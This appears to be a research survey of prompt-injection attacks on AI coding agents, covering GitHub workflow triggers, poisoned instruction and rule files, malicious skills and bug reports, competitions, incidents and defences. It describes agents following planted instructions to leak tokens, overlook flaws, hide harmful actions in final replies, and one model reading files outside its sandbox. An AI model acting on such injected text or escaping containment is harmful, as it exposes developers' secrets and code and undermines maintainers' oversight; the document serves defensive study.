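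When Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments and reran every item, compliance fell to zero. This matters in practice because GitHub already filters its cloud agent's input this way. But the result was almost certain from the start, since the census had selected attacks whose instructions were in HTML comments.

### Recommendations for projects

Nakibly and Babo advise projects to give an agent that reads issues no secrets and no write access beyond what its job requires. An agent that labels reports, for example, doesn't need a token that can change the code. They also say an agent's verdict alone should never open a security gate, since an attacker may have influenced it. These restrictions are the most dependable part of their advice because they limit the damage even when nobody notices the injection.

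They also recommend that software check who wrote a coordination note before acting on it. For approvals, a label that only maintainers can set is safer than a hidden comment that anyone can imitate.

Removing every hidden comment would also remove many projects' legitimate notes, so Nakibly and Babo prefer to remove only comments written by outsiders. But GitHub copies a project's own template guidance into pull requests that outsiders open, and a filter that checks only the account name would delete it. The project therefore needs to give the filter a list of template text to keep.

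### Visible text and private codebases

The 43 attacks are a lower bound for public projects. The census would not have counted the invented upload report, because its request was visible. It also leaves out code, instruction files and the messages that accompany changes, all of which agents read. It does not include attacks on build pipelines that involve no AI agent. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes one such campaign, in which someone posted at least 83 hidden commands to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes.

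No published study appears to have measured prompt injection in private repositories. Nakibly and Babo believe theirs is the first measurement of it on any code-hosting site. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports that 81.5% of contributions that year went to private repositories, which outside researchers cannot see. GitHub and the organisations that own these repositories could search them, but an organisation that found an attack might not want to publish it.

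The rate for public repositories can't simply be applied to private ones. At least 29 of the 43 posts by attackers came from accounts with no connection to the project, and such accounts can't post in a private repository. This suggests that hidden attacks are even rarer in private issues, but the census provides no evidence about dependencies, connected tools or web pages, the other ways to reach an agent working on private code.

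### Injections on the open web

Web pages are the only outside source with a large measurement. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and checked the matches by hand. They found about 15,300 injections in this search and two smaller sources combined. Around 70% were in parts of a page that browsers never display, and many of the rest were hidden in other ways, such as by matching the text colour to the background.

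Nakibly and Babo put the web's rate at roughly 13 injections per million pages, close to their 16 findings per million items on GitHub. The web figure is slightly too high because about 3,300 of the injections came from the two additional sources rather than the 1.2 billion addresses. Without them, the rate is about 10 per million. The similarity may also be a coincidence, since one study searched for phrases and the other for concealment, and both totals include much text that is not an attack.

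Attacks on the web and on GitHub had very different aims. On the web, more than half of the injections tried to make an AI system produce nonsense or otherwise fail, and the main targets were programs that collect pages in bulk. Only 13 of the 15,300 web injections tried to extract confidential information, compared with 19 of the 43 attacks on GitHub. An agent on GitHub often has a token worth stealing, and an attacker can check whether it does by reading the project's public configuration.

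Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models asked to summarise the page. Small models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% with plain text and 1.1% with the page's HTML code, which can reveal that a passage is hidden. Part of that drop came from models failing on the longer input, so it overstates the benefit of providing HTML. Summarising a page is much simpler than a coding agent's job, so these rates don't predict how often a coding agent would follow such instructions.

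Attacks on the web seem to be increasing. Google repeated its scans of a public web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though most were still crude. According to Abbi Labs' *Breakdown*, the security group Unit 42 reported in December 2026 that 531 web domains were serving the same file, disguised as a guide to backing up projects. The file contained instructions for coding agents to copy a project's entire recorded history to an outside server. For a private codebase, that would expose all the code, including any passwords someone had saved there and later deleted. Unit 42 does not know whether any agent followed the instructions.

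## Agents that run automatically on outside contributions

In the invented case, a maintainer read the upload report and assigned it to an agent, so a person had at least one chance to notice the odd request. Many public projects skip that step and run an agent whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request, often to label the issue or give the pull request a first review. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, 17 targeted agents that sort issues.

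### How a stranger's post starts an agent

A maintainer sets up an agent to run automatically with a workflow, a file in the repository that names an event and lists the steps GitHub should run when it happens. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow from OpenAI's public Codex project. When somebody opened an issue, a job put the issue's title and body into an agent's prompt, along with instructions to choose suitable labels. A later step applied whatever labels the agent returned. The settings allowed any GitHub user to start the agent.

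The agent has the same access as the job that runs it. This usually includes a token for the repository and a key for the AI company's service, and many agents can also run commands. Nobody from the project has to be present during a run, and in live tests by Isbarov and colleagues, each one typically took one or two minutes. A stranger could therefore open an issue at night, find a leaked key in the agent's public reply and use it before any maintainer was awake.

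Strangers can't normally write to a project's branches, so they propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* compares the two GitHub triggers for jobs that respond to pull requests. With the ordinary trigger, *pull_request*, a job started from a fork gets a read-only token and no other secrets. With *pull_request_target*, the job can use the project's secrets and a token that can also write. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, traces this privileged trigger to 2020, when maintainers had no way to label or comment on forks' pull requests automatically.

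The extra access is safe only if the job never runs the stranger's code. An AI reviewer needs a key to the AI company's service, which is a secret, so a project that wants strangers' changes reviewed automatically has a strong reason to choose the more dangerous trigger. Jobs that start from a new issue or comment can use secrets too.

These set-ups are common. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub for workflow files that mention the AI companies' ready-made agents and found about 30,300 for Anthropic's, 2,200 for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's. Many of these workflows may respond only to team members.

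Wang and colleagues analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI and found 881 in which an outsider's text could reach the prompt. An effective guard, such as a list of permitted users, protected 362 of these. Their software flagged the other 519, and manual review confirmed 496 as exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows. In 86.5% of the confirmed cases, the text could come from an issue's title or body.

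Wang and colleagues judged exploitability by reading the workflows, without attacking them. Only 103 of the 496 passed the text to an agent with tools of its own. In the rest, a model produced an answer and a later step acted on it, which usually gives an attacker less freedom. Most of the guards were settings built into the ready-made agent, but only 21 of the 1,033 AI components the researchers examined had a setting to restrict who could start them.

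### Testing attacks in live pipelines

Whether an injection succeeds depends partly on details of the pipeline, such as where a job leaves its token and which network connections it allows. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to include those details. For each run, it creates a temporary repository, installs a real workflow and posts the attack as a pull request, issue or comment. It then waits for the job to finish, checks the result and deletes the repository. The researchers attacked only their own repositories and accounts.

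The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. They used the providers' published examples unchanged, except that they switched Google's to the privileged trigger because it could not otherwise use secrets on a fork's pull request.

Not every scenario suited every workflow, which left 23 combinations to test. Fifteen worked against at least one model:

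| Aim of the attack | Combinations tested | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 10 | 5 |
| Make an AI reviewer overlook a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's AI bill | 4 | 4 |

Every provider's workflow was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. For most scenarios, GitInject checked the repository for evidence that the attack had succeeded, such as a token in a public comment. For corrupted reviews, an AI judge decided whether the reviewer had missed the flaw, and the researchers then read each verdict.

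Each attack ran five times on each model, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result. But with only five runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, which would be enough for an attacker who can keep opening pull requests.

The same group also ran three existing simulators on 69 attack set-ups, 14 of which succeeded in live pipelines. The best simulator caught four of the 14 and the other two caught none, largely because a simulated terminal lacks the files that a real job leaves behind. A project that tests its agent only in simulation could easily conclude that a vulnerable agent is safe.

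### Instruction files from an unmerged change

GitInject's central result concerns instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which the harness loads as trusted guidance. This is reasonable when a maintainer has merged the file, but an automatic reviewer often works on a copy of the project with the proposed change already applied. If a stranger's pull request adds or alters an instruction file, the harness loads the stranger's version as trusted guidance before the agent has looked at the change.

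In one scenario, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values, and an instruction file that narrowed what the reviewer should comment on. Anthropic's reviewer followed the file and reported only unrelated problems. Without the file, the same reviewer found the flaw. The attack only had to influence the scope of the review, so it didn't need access to a terminal or a secret.

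Isbarov and colleagues also sent the same requests through the pull request's description, which the agent receives as ordinary text. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model by either route, excluding those meant to run up the owner's bill.

| Model | Text of a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
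| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused everything that came as ordinary text, but seven of the nine complied with both instruction files. The wording made little difference. When an AI model rephrased two of the attacks ten times each, all the versions in an instruction file worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all the versions in a pull request's description failed.

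Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, although older models from the same companies had complied. A model can evidently refuse a suspicious instruction even when the harness presents it as the owner's. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, also the newest model from its company in the test, obeyed both files, so a project can't assume that upgrading will solve the problem. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. Nakibly and Babo's replay included newer models but did not test instruction files.

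The choice of trigger limits how far some of these results apply. The Claude and Codex reviewers ran on the ordinary trigger, under which GitHub gives a fork's pull request no secrets. The withheld secrets would include the AI company's key, which the agent needs to run, so a project with either set-up is exposed to strangers only if it has found another way to run the agent for them. A read-only token is also of little use to a thief in a public repository, so the corrupted review is the more worrying result with this trigger.

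The problem extends beyond GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues wrote similar Claude-based reviewers for GitLab, another code-hosting site, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Both instruction-file attacks worked in all five runs on each site. On Hugging Face, the request to leak a token also worked every time when it was placed in the pull request's description, where it had failed on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the description from the instruction file, but they did not confirm this.

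### What each countermeasure costs

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine scenarios that arrive by pull request. They also gave each protected agent five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting a missing test, to see how much useful work it could still do.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Repository credentials not stored | 6 | 5 |
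| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Agent can comment but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Recommended combination: credentials not stored, fewer tools, Markdown files removed | 2 | 4 |
| Filter on authors | 0 | 4 |
| Recommended combination plus filter on authors | 0 | 3 |

The step that copies a project's files into a job normally saves the repository token with them, where a misled agent can find it. Adding the line *persist-credentials: false* to the workflow prevents this. It stopped three attacks without causing any ordinary task to fail, so every project can reasonably adopt it, with or without an AI agent. It can't protect other secrets, such as the AI company's key.

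Blocking the agent from running certain commands stopped all the theft attacks in the test, but the agent then failed a review task that needed a terminal. The restriction did not prevent corrupted reviews, because an agent can overlook a flaw without using any tools.

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md are written in Markdown, a simple text format, so removing all Markdown files stops the agent from reading an outside contributor's version. It also removes documentation, which a reviewer may need. This defence may not last, since AI companies keep adding new kinds of configuration file, and a filter for one format would miss files in other formats.

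The recommended combination did not stop two attacks. In one, text in the pull request's description led the AI reviewer to approve a flawed change. This worked only on GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models, so a project could reduce the risk by choosing a stronger model. The other used a very long description to make the agent do expensive work. It cost the owner about $1.11 per pull request when the model complied and $0.32 even when it refused.

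Letting the agent comment but not merge stopped none of the nine attacks. This restriction prevents a misled agent from merging a bad change by itself, but a maintainer may still rely on the agent's misleading review.

The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they came from outsiders, for whom it refuses to run the agent. Its score of four tasks out of five probably understates how much useful work the filter can block, because a project that receives most of its changes from strangers would lose most of its automatic reviews. The filter also can't help if a maintainer has already merged a malicious instruction file.

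### Changes to GitHub's defaults

In June 2026, GitHub made the privileged trigger harder to misuse. By default, its standard step for copying files no longer fetches a fork's code in a job with that trigger (GitHub, 2026). This should also keep the agent from reading a fork's instruction file. The change doesn't cover jobs that fetch the code by other means or start from a comment, and it doesn't affect the ordinary trigger.

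A further default policy blocks the privileged trigger in public repositories that have not set their own policy. GitHub scheduled the policy to be enforced from 2 December 2026 in repositories that were already on a trial version. A project can still explicitly allow the trigger, and one that depends on automatic AI review may well do so. Neither change affects agents that start when someone opens an issue, which was the most common entry point that Wang and colleagues found.

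### Approval before the agent runs

A project can also require a maintainer to approve each job before it starts. GitHub has required this for pull requests from first-time contributors since 2021, according to Houwing. Isbarov and colleagues left approval out of their comparison of defences because the review would no longer be automatic.

Every attack in GitInject fails if the maintainer withholds approval, because the agent never runs. Once the maintainer approves, the agent reads the same text with the same access as before. In the formula for merged vulnerable code, requiring approval lowers the chance that hostile text reaches the agent but doesn't change the chance that the agent follows instructions in it.

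The benefit therefore depends on what the maintainer checks. A maintainer who only checks that a pull request isn't spam will approve most well-disguised attacks. A careful check would cover the raw text, including anything GitHub hides, and any change to an instruction file or workflow, which is much of the reading that the automatic reviewer was supposed to save. A rule for first-time contributors also stops helping once an attacker has had a harmless fix accepted.

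Approval is still useful because it prevents an attacker from setting off dozens of runs overnight and gives maintainers a chance to notice an unfamiliar account. But a project that relies on approval should restrict the agent's access as tightly as it would without it.

### The Cline compromise

In February 2026 an exposed publishing token led to an unauthorised release of a Cline product. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the incident to 21 December 2025, when the company added an agent to sort incoming issues on its public repository. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands.

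The issue agent had no permission to change the code, but its job shared a cache of files saved for reuse with the nightly job that published new versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could have planted files in the cache for the publishing job to use, and that job held the company's publishing tokens.

Security researcher Adnan Khan worked out this route and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until Khan published it on 9 February. The company removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry that distributes its command-line program, and left the exposed one active.

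On 17 February someone used that token to publish a new version of the program. It was identical to the previous release except for an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, on the user's computer. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later. It found no malicious code, no stolen user data and no unauthorised change to its repository, and its code-editor extensions were unaffected.

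The unauthorised release was a real attack on users, even though what it installed was harmless. The evidence about the injection is less direct, because Cline describes how an issue could have exposed the token but does not show that the intruder took each step. The token's replacement failed because of an ordinary human mistake.

Code review could not have stopped this release, because the altered package never passed through the repository. Cline has since removed its issue-sorting agents and says any future ones will have read-only access and no terminal. It has also stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens.

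### Comment and Control

Two months later, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that products from three large companies had a similar weakness. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) includes Guan's account of the attacks, which took place entirely within GitHub. The attacker put instructions in a pull request or issue, and the agent returned the stolen credentials in a comment or proposed change. Two researchers from Johns Hopkins University assisted Guan, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

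Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, an AI reviewer, followed instructions in a pull request's title and posted its own credentials as a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its key in reply to an issue and some follow-up comments. Both tools could start without any action by a maintainer. But the attack on Anthropic's tool only worked if the project gave secrets to jobs run on outsiders' pull requests, which GitHub doesn't do by default.

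GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because a person had to assign the issue to it. Guan hid the instructions in a comment that GitHub doesn't display, so the person who assigned the issue saw only a harmless request, not everything the agent would read. GitHub had also removed secrets from the agent's terminal, scanned outgoing changes for credentials and limited network access. Guan got past all three protections by having the agent put the credentials in a pull request, which it was allowed to create.

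These were demonstrations, and Guan reported no theft from anyone else's project. Anthropic paid Guan a reward of $100, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, blocked the command that Guan had used and replied that the tool was not designed to withstand prompt injection. Guan objected that blocking one command achieves little when others do the same job, and instead recommended listing the few tools an agent may use. GitHub closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and called the weakness a limitation of the current design. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* criticised the companies for not publicising the flaws.

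Later work suggests that the weakness extended beyond the cases Guan found. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how a public issue, handled by Google's agent, gave its researchers editing rights over a Google cloud project.

### Who can start GitHub's agent and approve its changes

GitHub's rules for its own coding agent are stricter than those of many workflows that projects build themselves. Someone with write access has to start the agent, a person has to review and merge its draft pull request, and the person who requested the work can't approve that pull request.

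The agent can't mark its own draft as ready for review. GitHub credits the person who requested the work as co-author and links each change to a log of the agent's session, so a reviewer can trace where an unexpected edit came from.

By default, build jobs on the agent's changes need separate approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains this rule by comparing the agent to an outside contributor. GitHub advises approvers to check changes to workflow files especially carefully, since these files control what the jobs do.

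Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this approval off so that tests start immediately. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository. Review before merging would still happen, but only after the code had run.

Organisations can also limit who can start jobs of any kind. By default, everyone with write access can start them, but rules that GitHub (2026) introduced in June let an organisation separate the right to contribute code from the right to run the pipeline. For example, a contractor could propose changes without being able to start a job with access to publishing keys.

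## Agents that a developer starts on outside material

Strangers can't post issues in a private codebase, but its developers still download other people's work. They ask agents to get unfamiliar repositories running, copy popular rule files into their projects and install plugins. A trusted employee starts the agent, so limits on who may start it do not help. The agent also often runs on the developer's own computer, where it can reach the private code and the developer's passwords.

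### How outside text gains the developer's permissions

Suppose a developer at a company with a private codebase wants to try an image-processing library. The developer downloads the library's repository, opens a coding agent in that folder and asks it to get the examples working. The agent's harness runs under the developer's account, so unless something restricts it, the operating system lets it open whatever the developer can open, including other projects and saved keys.

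The harness loads any instruction files in the folder, and the agent reads the README and set-up notes because the task requires them. If one of these texts contains a hostile instruction and the model follows it, the harness runs the resulting command, at once or after the developer approves it. The operating system treats the command as the developer's own, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or log in.

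Hostile code can also run without the model following an injected instruction. Installing a package or running a test suite executes code that outsiders wrote, again under the developer's account, and an agent may do either as a normal part of its task. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would be just as exposed, but an agent can install and run a lot of code in a few minutes with nobody watching.

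A coding agent's plugin may contain skills (files of instructions for particular kinds of task), scripts and connections to outside services. Red Hat Developer (2026) warns that every component of a Claude Code plugin has all of the user's permissions and runs without a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer. A skill can start a script that contacts an outside service, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin.

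Publishing a skill takes little more than a text file and a week-old GitHub account. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 public skills and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them, according to Liu and colleagues. Agents often follow malicious skills. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) summarises an August 2026 experiment in which Yang and colleagues attacked agents using 2,826 malicious skill files. About 96% of the attacks succeeded on Google's Gemini CLI, and 72–74% on Qwen Code.

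### Poisoned rule files in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an early large experiment on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two products that put an agent in a code editor. The researchers used five popular rule files, which describe a project's coding conventions and which developers often copy from public collections. They paired each file with a suitable real project and inserted 314 hostile instructions into the rule files, one at a time. The instructions covered 70 techniques from a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In each test, the researchers asked the editor to reorganise the project's code according to the rules and recorded the commands it ran.

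When Cursor chose the model, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. Compliance also depended on the software around the model. On one project, the researchers ran the same two models in both editors. Claude 4 Sonnet complied with 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 76.8% in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot.

These figures describe mid-2025 versions with automatic approval switched on, and each attack ran only once. The scoring also favored the attacker, since a partly completed command could count as a success. But in a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything intended. Many of the attacks only gathered information about the computer. Attempts to send data out succeeded less often, 55.6% of the time, though only nine of the 314 instructions were of that kind.

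The developer's wording had little effect. For each of five different requests, between 15 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeded. Changing the attacker's wording had a much larger effect. When the researchers removed the text that made the command look like a legitimate and urgent part of the job, only zero or one of 20 attacks succeeded in two of the versions they tried.

### How the developer's request changes the risk

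The task can matter much more than its wording. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered files in 20 real repositories so that running them would send a planted secret to a simulated attacker's server. Some of the altered files contained the hostile code, while others called a script deeper in the repository. The researchers gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, four tasks in four styles of request and with three sets of extra guidance, for a total of 1,920 runs.

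| Task | Runs in which the secret was sent |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

An agent tends to inspect a project's configuration when installing it, but when running tests it treats the test files as something to execute. In runs where the agent had read the altered file, it warned the user 36% of the time during installation but only 11% when running tests. Running tests was also the riskiest task in smaller comparisons with other agents and models, in which Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted best overall.

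This is consistent with the earlier result on wording, because a harness loads a rule file for almost any task, while a poisoned test file has no effect until somebody runs it.

Zhu and colleagues collected 635 real prompts from social media to get realistic styles of request. Very short, vague requests cut the odds of a successful attack by about 29% compared with standard ones. In one project, the agent made 52 tool calls on the standard request and eventually reached the poisoned tests, but on the short request it stopped after 37 calls, before reaching them. Writing vaguer requests is not much of a defence, because the agent missed the tests only by doing less work.

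Some runs included explicit security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. Agents given these rules issued more warnings, but thefts did not clearly fall, often because the agent warned the developer only after the hostile code had run. A late warning still lets the developer replace a stolen key.

### Malicious bug reports

Developers also hand bug reports to agents on their own machines. Singh, Yang and Chen (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, wrote malicious reports for Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, and 66.5% of them got past every safeguard. A longer account on Daniel Vaughan's website, also titled *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), breaks down the 4,176 runs by what the report requested:

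| Request in the report | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install an invented package that resembles a real one | 96.6% |
| Change a settings or instruction file to turn off approval prompts | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that contacts the attacker | 59.8% |
| Write a script that overloads the computer | 24.9% |

Compliance varied with the model, not the product. GPT-5.3 Codex complied 84.8% of the time in both Codex Desktop and Cursor, and Sonnet 4.6 complied 41.1% of the time in both Cursor and Claude Code. Nearly all refusals came from the models, and the harnesses' safeguards contributed almost nothing in this test, although the 2025 comparison of Cursor and Copilot showed that harnesses can make a difference.

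Sonnet 4.6 refused every request for a hidden script or an overload, but accepted 83.3% of the requests to install an invented package. Adding a package is a normal part of fixing a bug, and nothing in the report shows that this one is hostile. Better judgement by the model may not help much, so the harness would need to check the package against the team's approved list.

All 696 malicious reports in the benchmark came from six original issues in two Python projects, so it is less varied than its size suggests. Translating the text or changing its formatting made no measurable difference. The 66.5% figure would have been lower if more of the requests had involved overload scripts and fewer had involved packages.

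### A public competition

In these experiments the researchers chose the attacks in advance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents, and in these the attacker controlled something like a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description.

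An attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message. In the coding scenarios this happened in 2.51% of attempts, compared with 4.82% for agents using other tools and 3.13% for agents operating a computer through its screen. Across all scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%.

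The attackers had advantages that real attackers would usually lack. They could read the agent's conversation so far, knew exactly which action to aim for, and saw how the model responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks that must succeed in a single turn. But the attempts counted include the participants' experiments and early failures, which lower the rates.

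Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of 37 scenarios, and they kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the sampled attacks that worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a developer uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant one.

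### The companies' own figures

AI companies report some tests of this kind in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, and in February 2026 VentureBeat called it the only developer to publish numbers. Some of its tests use adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the model does and are therefore harder to resist than a fixed list of injections. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026).

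Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* draws a less favourable conclusion from the same card. It says that Mythos 5, the version of the model with looser safeguards, had become worse at blocking injections, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines. The two accounts may be comparing Mythos 5 with different models. Anthropic places its scores on coding safety tests between those of Opus 4.8 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, so it could be better than one and worse than the other.

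In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside injection benchmark. But *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable 5.1's safeguards pass some requests to a fallback model, and that every successful attack in the card's own tests ran on that fallback. A developer's protection therefore also depends on the weakest model that may handle the work.

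A finished product can have protections beyond model training. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who said that successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 fell to "~0" when the company added injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode. This is Anthropic's account of its own tests, and "~0" could still mean a noticeable number of successful attacks across millions of sessions.

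### Why these rates can't be ranked

Models have probably become more resistant, but much of the two-hundredfold gap between 84% in 2025 and 0.41% in 2026 comes from what each test counted. Liu and colleagues used wording that agents tended to obey and switched off approval. Zhu and colleagues planted code that could do damage without the model obeying any instructions. Many of the requests in *IssueTrojanBench* looked like ordinary development work.

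The success rates in the competition depended heavily on how attacks were scored and which ones were used. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its rate was 8.5% because an attack counted only if the model also hid it, which happened in about half of those cases. When the organisers later reran a selection of attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, the rates for the same models rose, from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus 4.5.

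Results for one model can also differ sharply between settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. An attack success rate is therefore most useful for comparing models within one test.

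### Low rates and cheap attempts

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chances here, as they do with bug reports. If each attempt has a 0.41% chance of success, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. The Opus 4.6 figures suggest that real repeated attempts help the attacker less than independent ones would. At 17.8% each, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, but in more than a fifth of cases all the real attempts failed.

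An attacker who publishes a poisoned repository or rule file doesn't need to keep trying against the same developer. If *n* developers open it with an agent and the average chance of success is *p*, the expected number of victims is

E(victims) = n × p

At a rate of 0.41%, an attack that reaches 10,000 developers would compromise 41 computers on average. This average holds even if the outcomes aren't independent, but the actual number could vary widely if many of the developers use the same agent. The calculation assumes that the rate from the test applies to these developers, and a well-prepared attacker might do better. Reaching one more developer takes almost no extra effort.

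### Two cases in which reviewing the code was not enough

A cautious team might have somebody review outside code before an agent uses it. Plugin marketplaces do something similar through pinning. They record an identifier for the exact version that somebody reviewed, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. In September 2026, researchers at Air Security showed that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked what they received.

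Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. The attack required no click from the developer, and even a perfect review would not have prevented it, because the code that ran was not the code that had been reviewed. To fix this, the agent only needs to compare the downloaded code with the identifier and stop if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

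In a June demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding AI security flaws, the harmful command was stored outside the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project's software stopped with an ordinary error message that recommended a set-up step. Claude Code carried out the step, which started a script that fetched a setting from the internet and ran it as a command. The command gave the researchers control of the computer under the developer's account.

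No file in the repository contained that command, and the attacker could replace it at any time without changing the project. SecurityWeek adds that an attacker could spread the link through job advertisements or tutorials. The script that ran whatever it received was in the repository, however, and a reviewer who asked why a setting needed to be executed could have caught it. The claim that no reviewer could have seen the attack is therefore slightly overstated, although a reviewer could not have learned what the command would do when someone ran it.

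Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show developers everything a set-up command will run, including scripts it starts and anything those scripts download. They also advise developers to treat set-up instructions from unfamiliar projects as untrusted code, even when an agent recommends following them.

### Limiting the damage whatever the model does

The most direct protection is to run the agent in a container or virtual machine, an isolated environment that holds only the files for the current task. In the 0DIN demonstration, the attacker would then have gained control of a disposable environment instead of the developer's whole computer. But isolation can fail. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low in severity.

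Another approach is to check an agent's system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files or make network connections. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts these calls. Because the checks don't depend on how the model interprets its input, they can also cover code that runs unnoticed inside a package. The paper's test set combines 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent, including a malicious tool and a poisoned dependency.

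Restricting the network would have stopped most of the thefts described here. The secrets in *Beyond the Payload* had to reach an outside server, and the 0DIN script had to fetch its command, though stopping that fetch would require blocking address look-ups as well as web traffic. But developers need the network to install packages. When OpenAI added internet access to its cloud version of Codex in 2025, it left the access off by default and let users allow selected sites or common package sources, according to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*.

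Allowing a package source is still risky because anyone may be able to publish there. According to the account of *IssueTrojanBench* on Vaughan's site, the network setting in Codex's command-line version could not allow one package while blocking another. A team can instead install approved packages first and then run the agent offline.

Developers can also keep secrets out of the agent's reach. An agent working on a downloaded library doesn't need the keys to the company's cloud account, and a key that opens only one project and expires within an hour is much less useful to a thief. Keeping secrets away from the agent removes the private-data part of the lethal trifecta if the company's own code isn't in the same environment.

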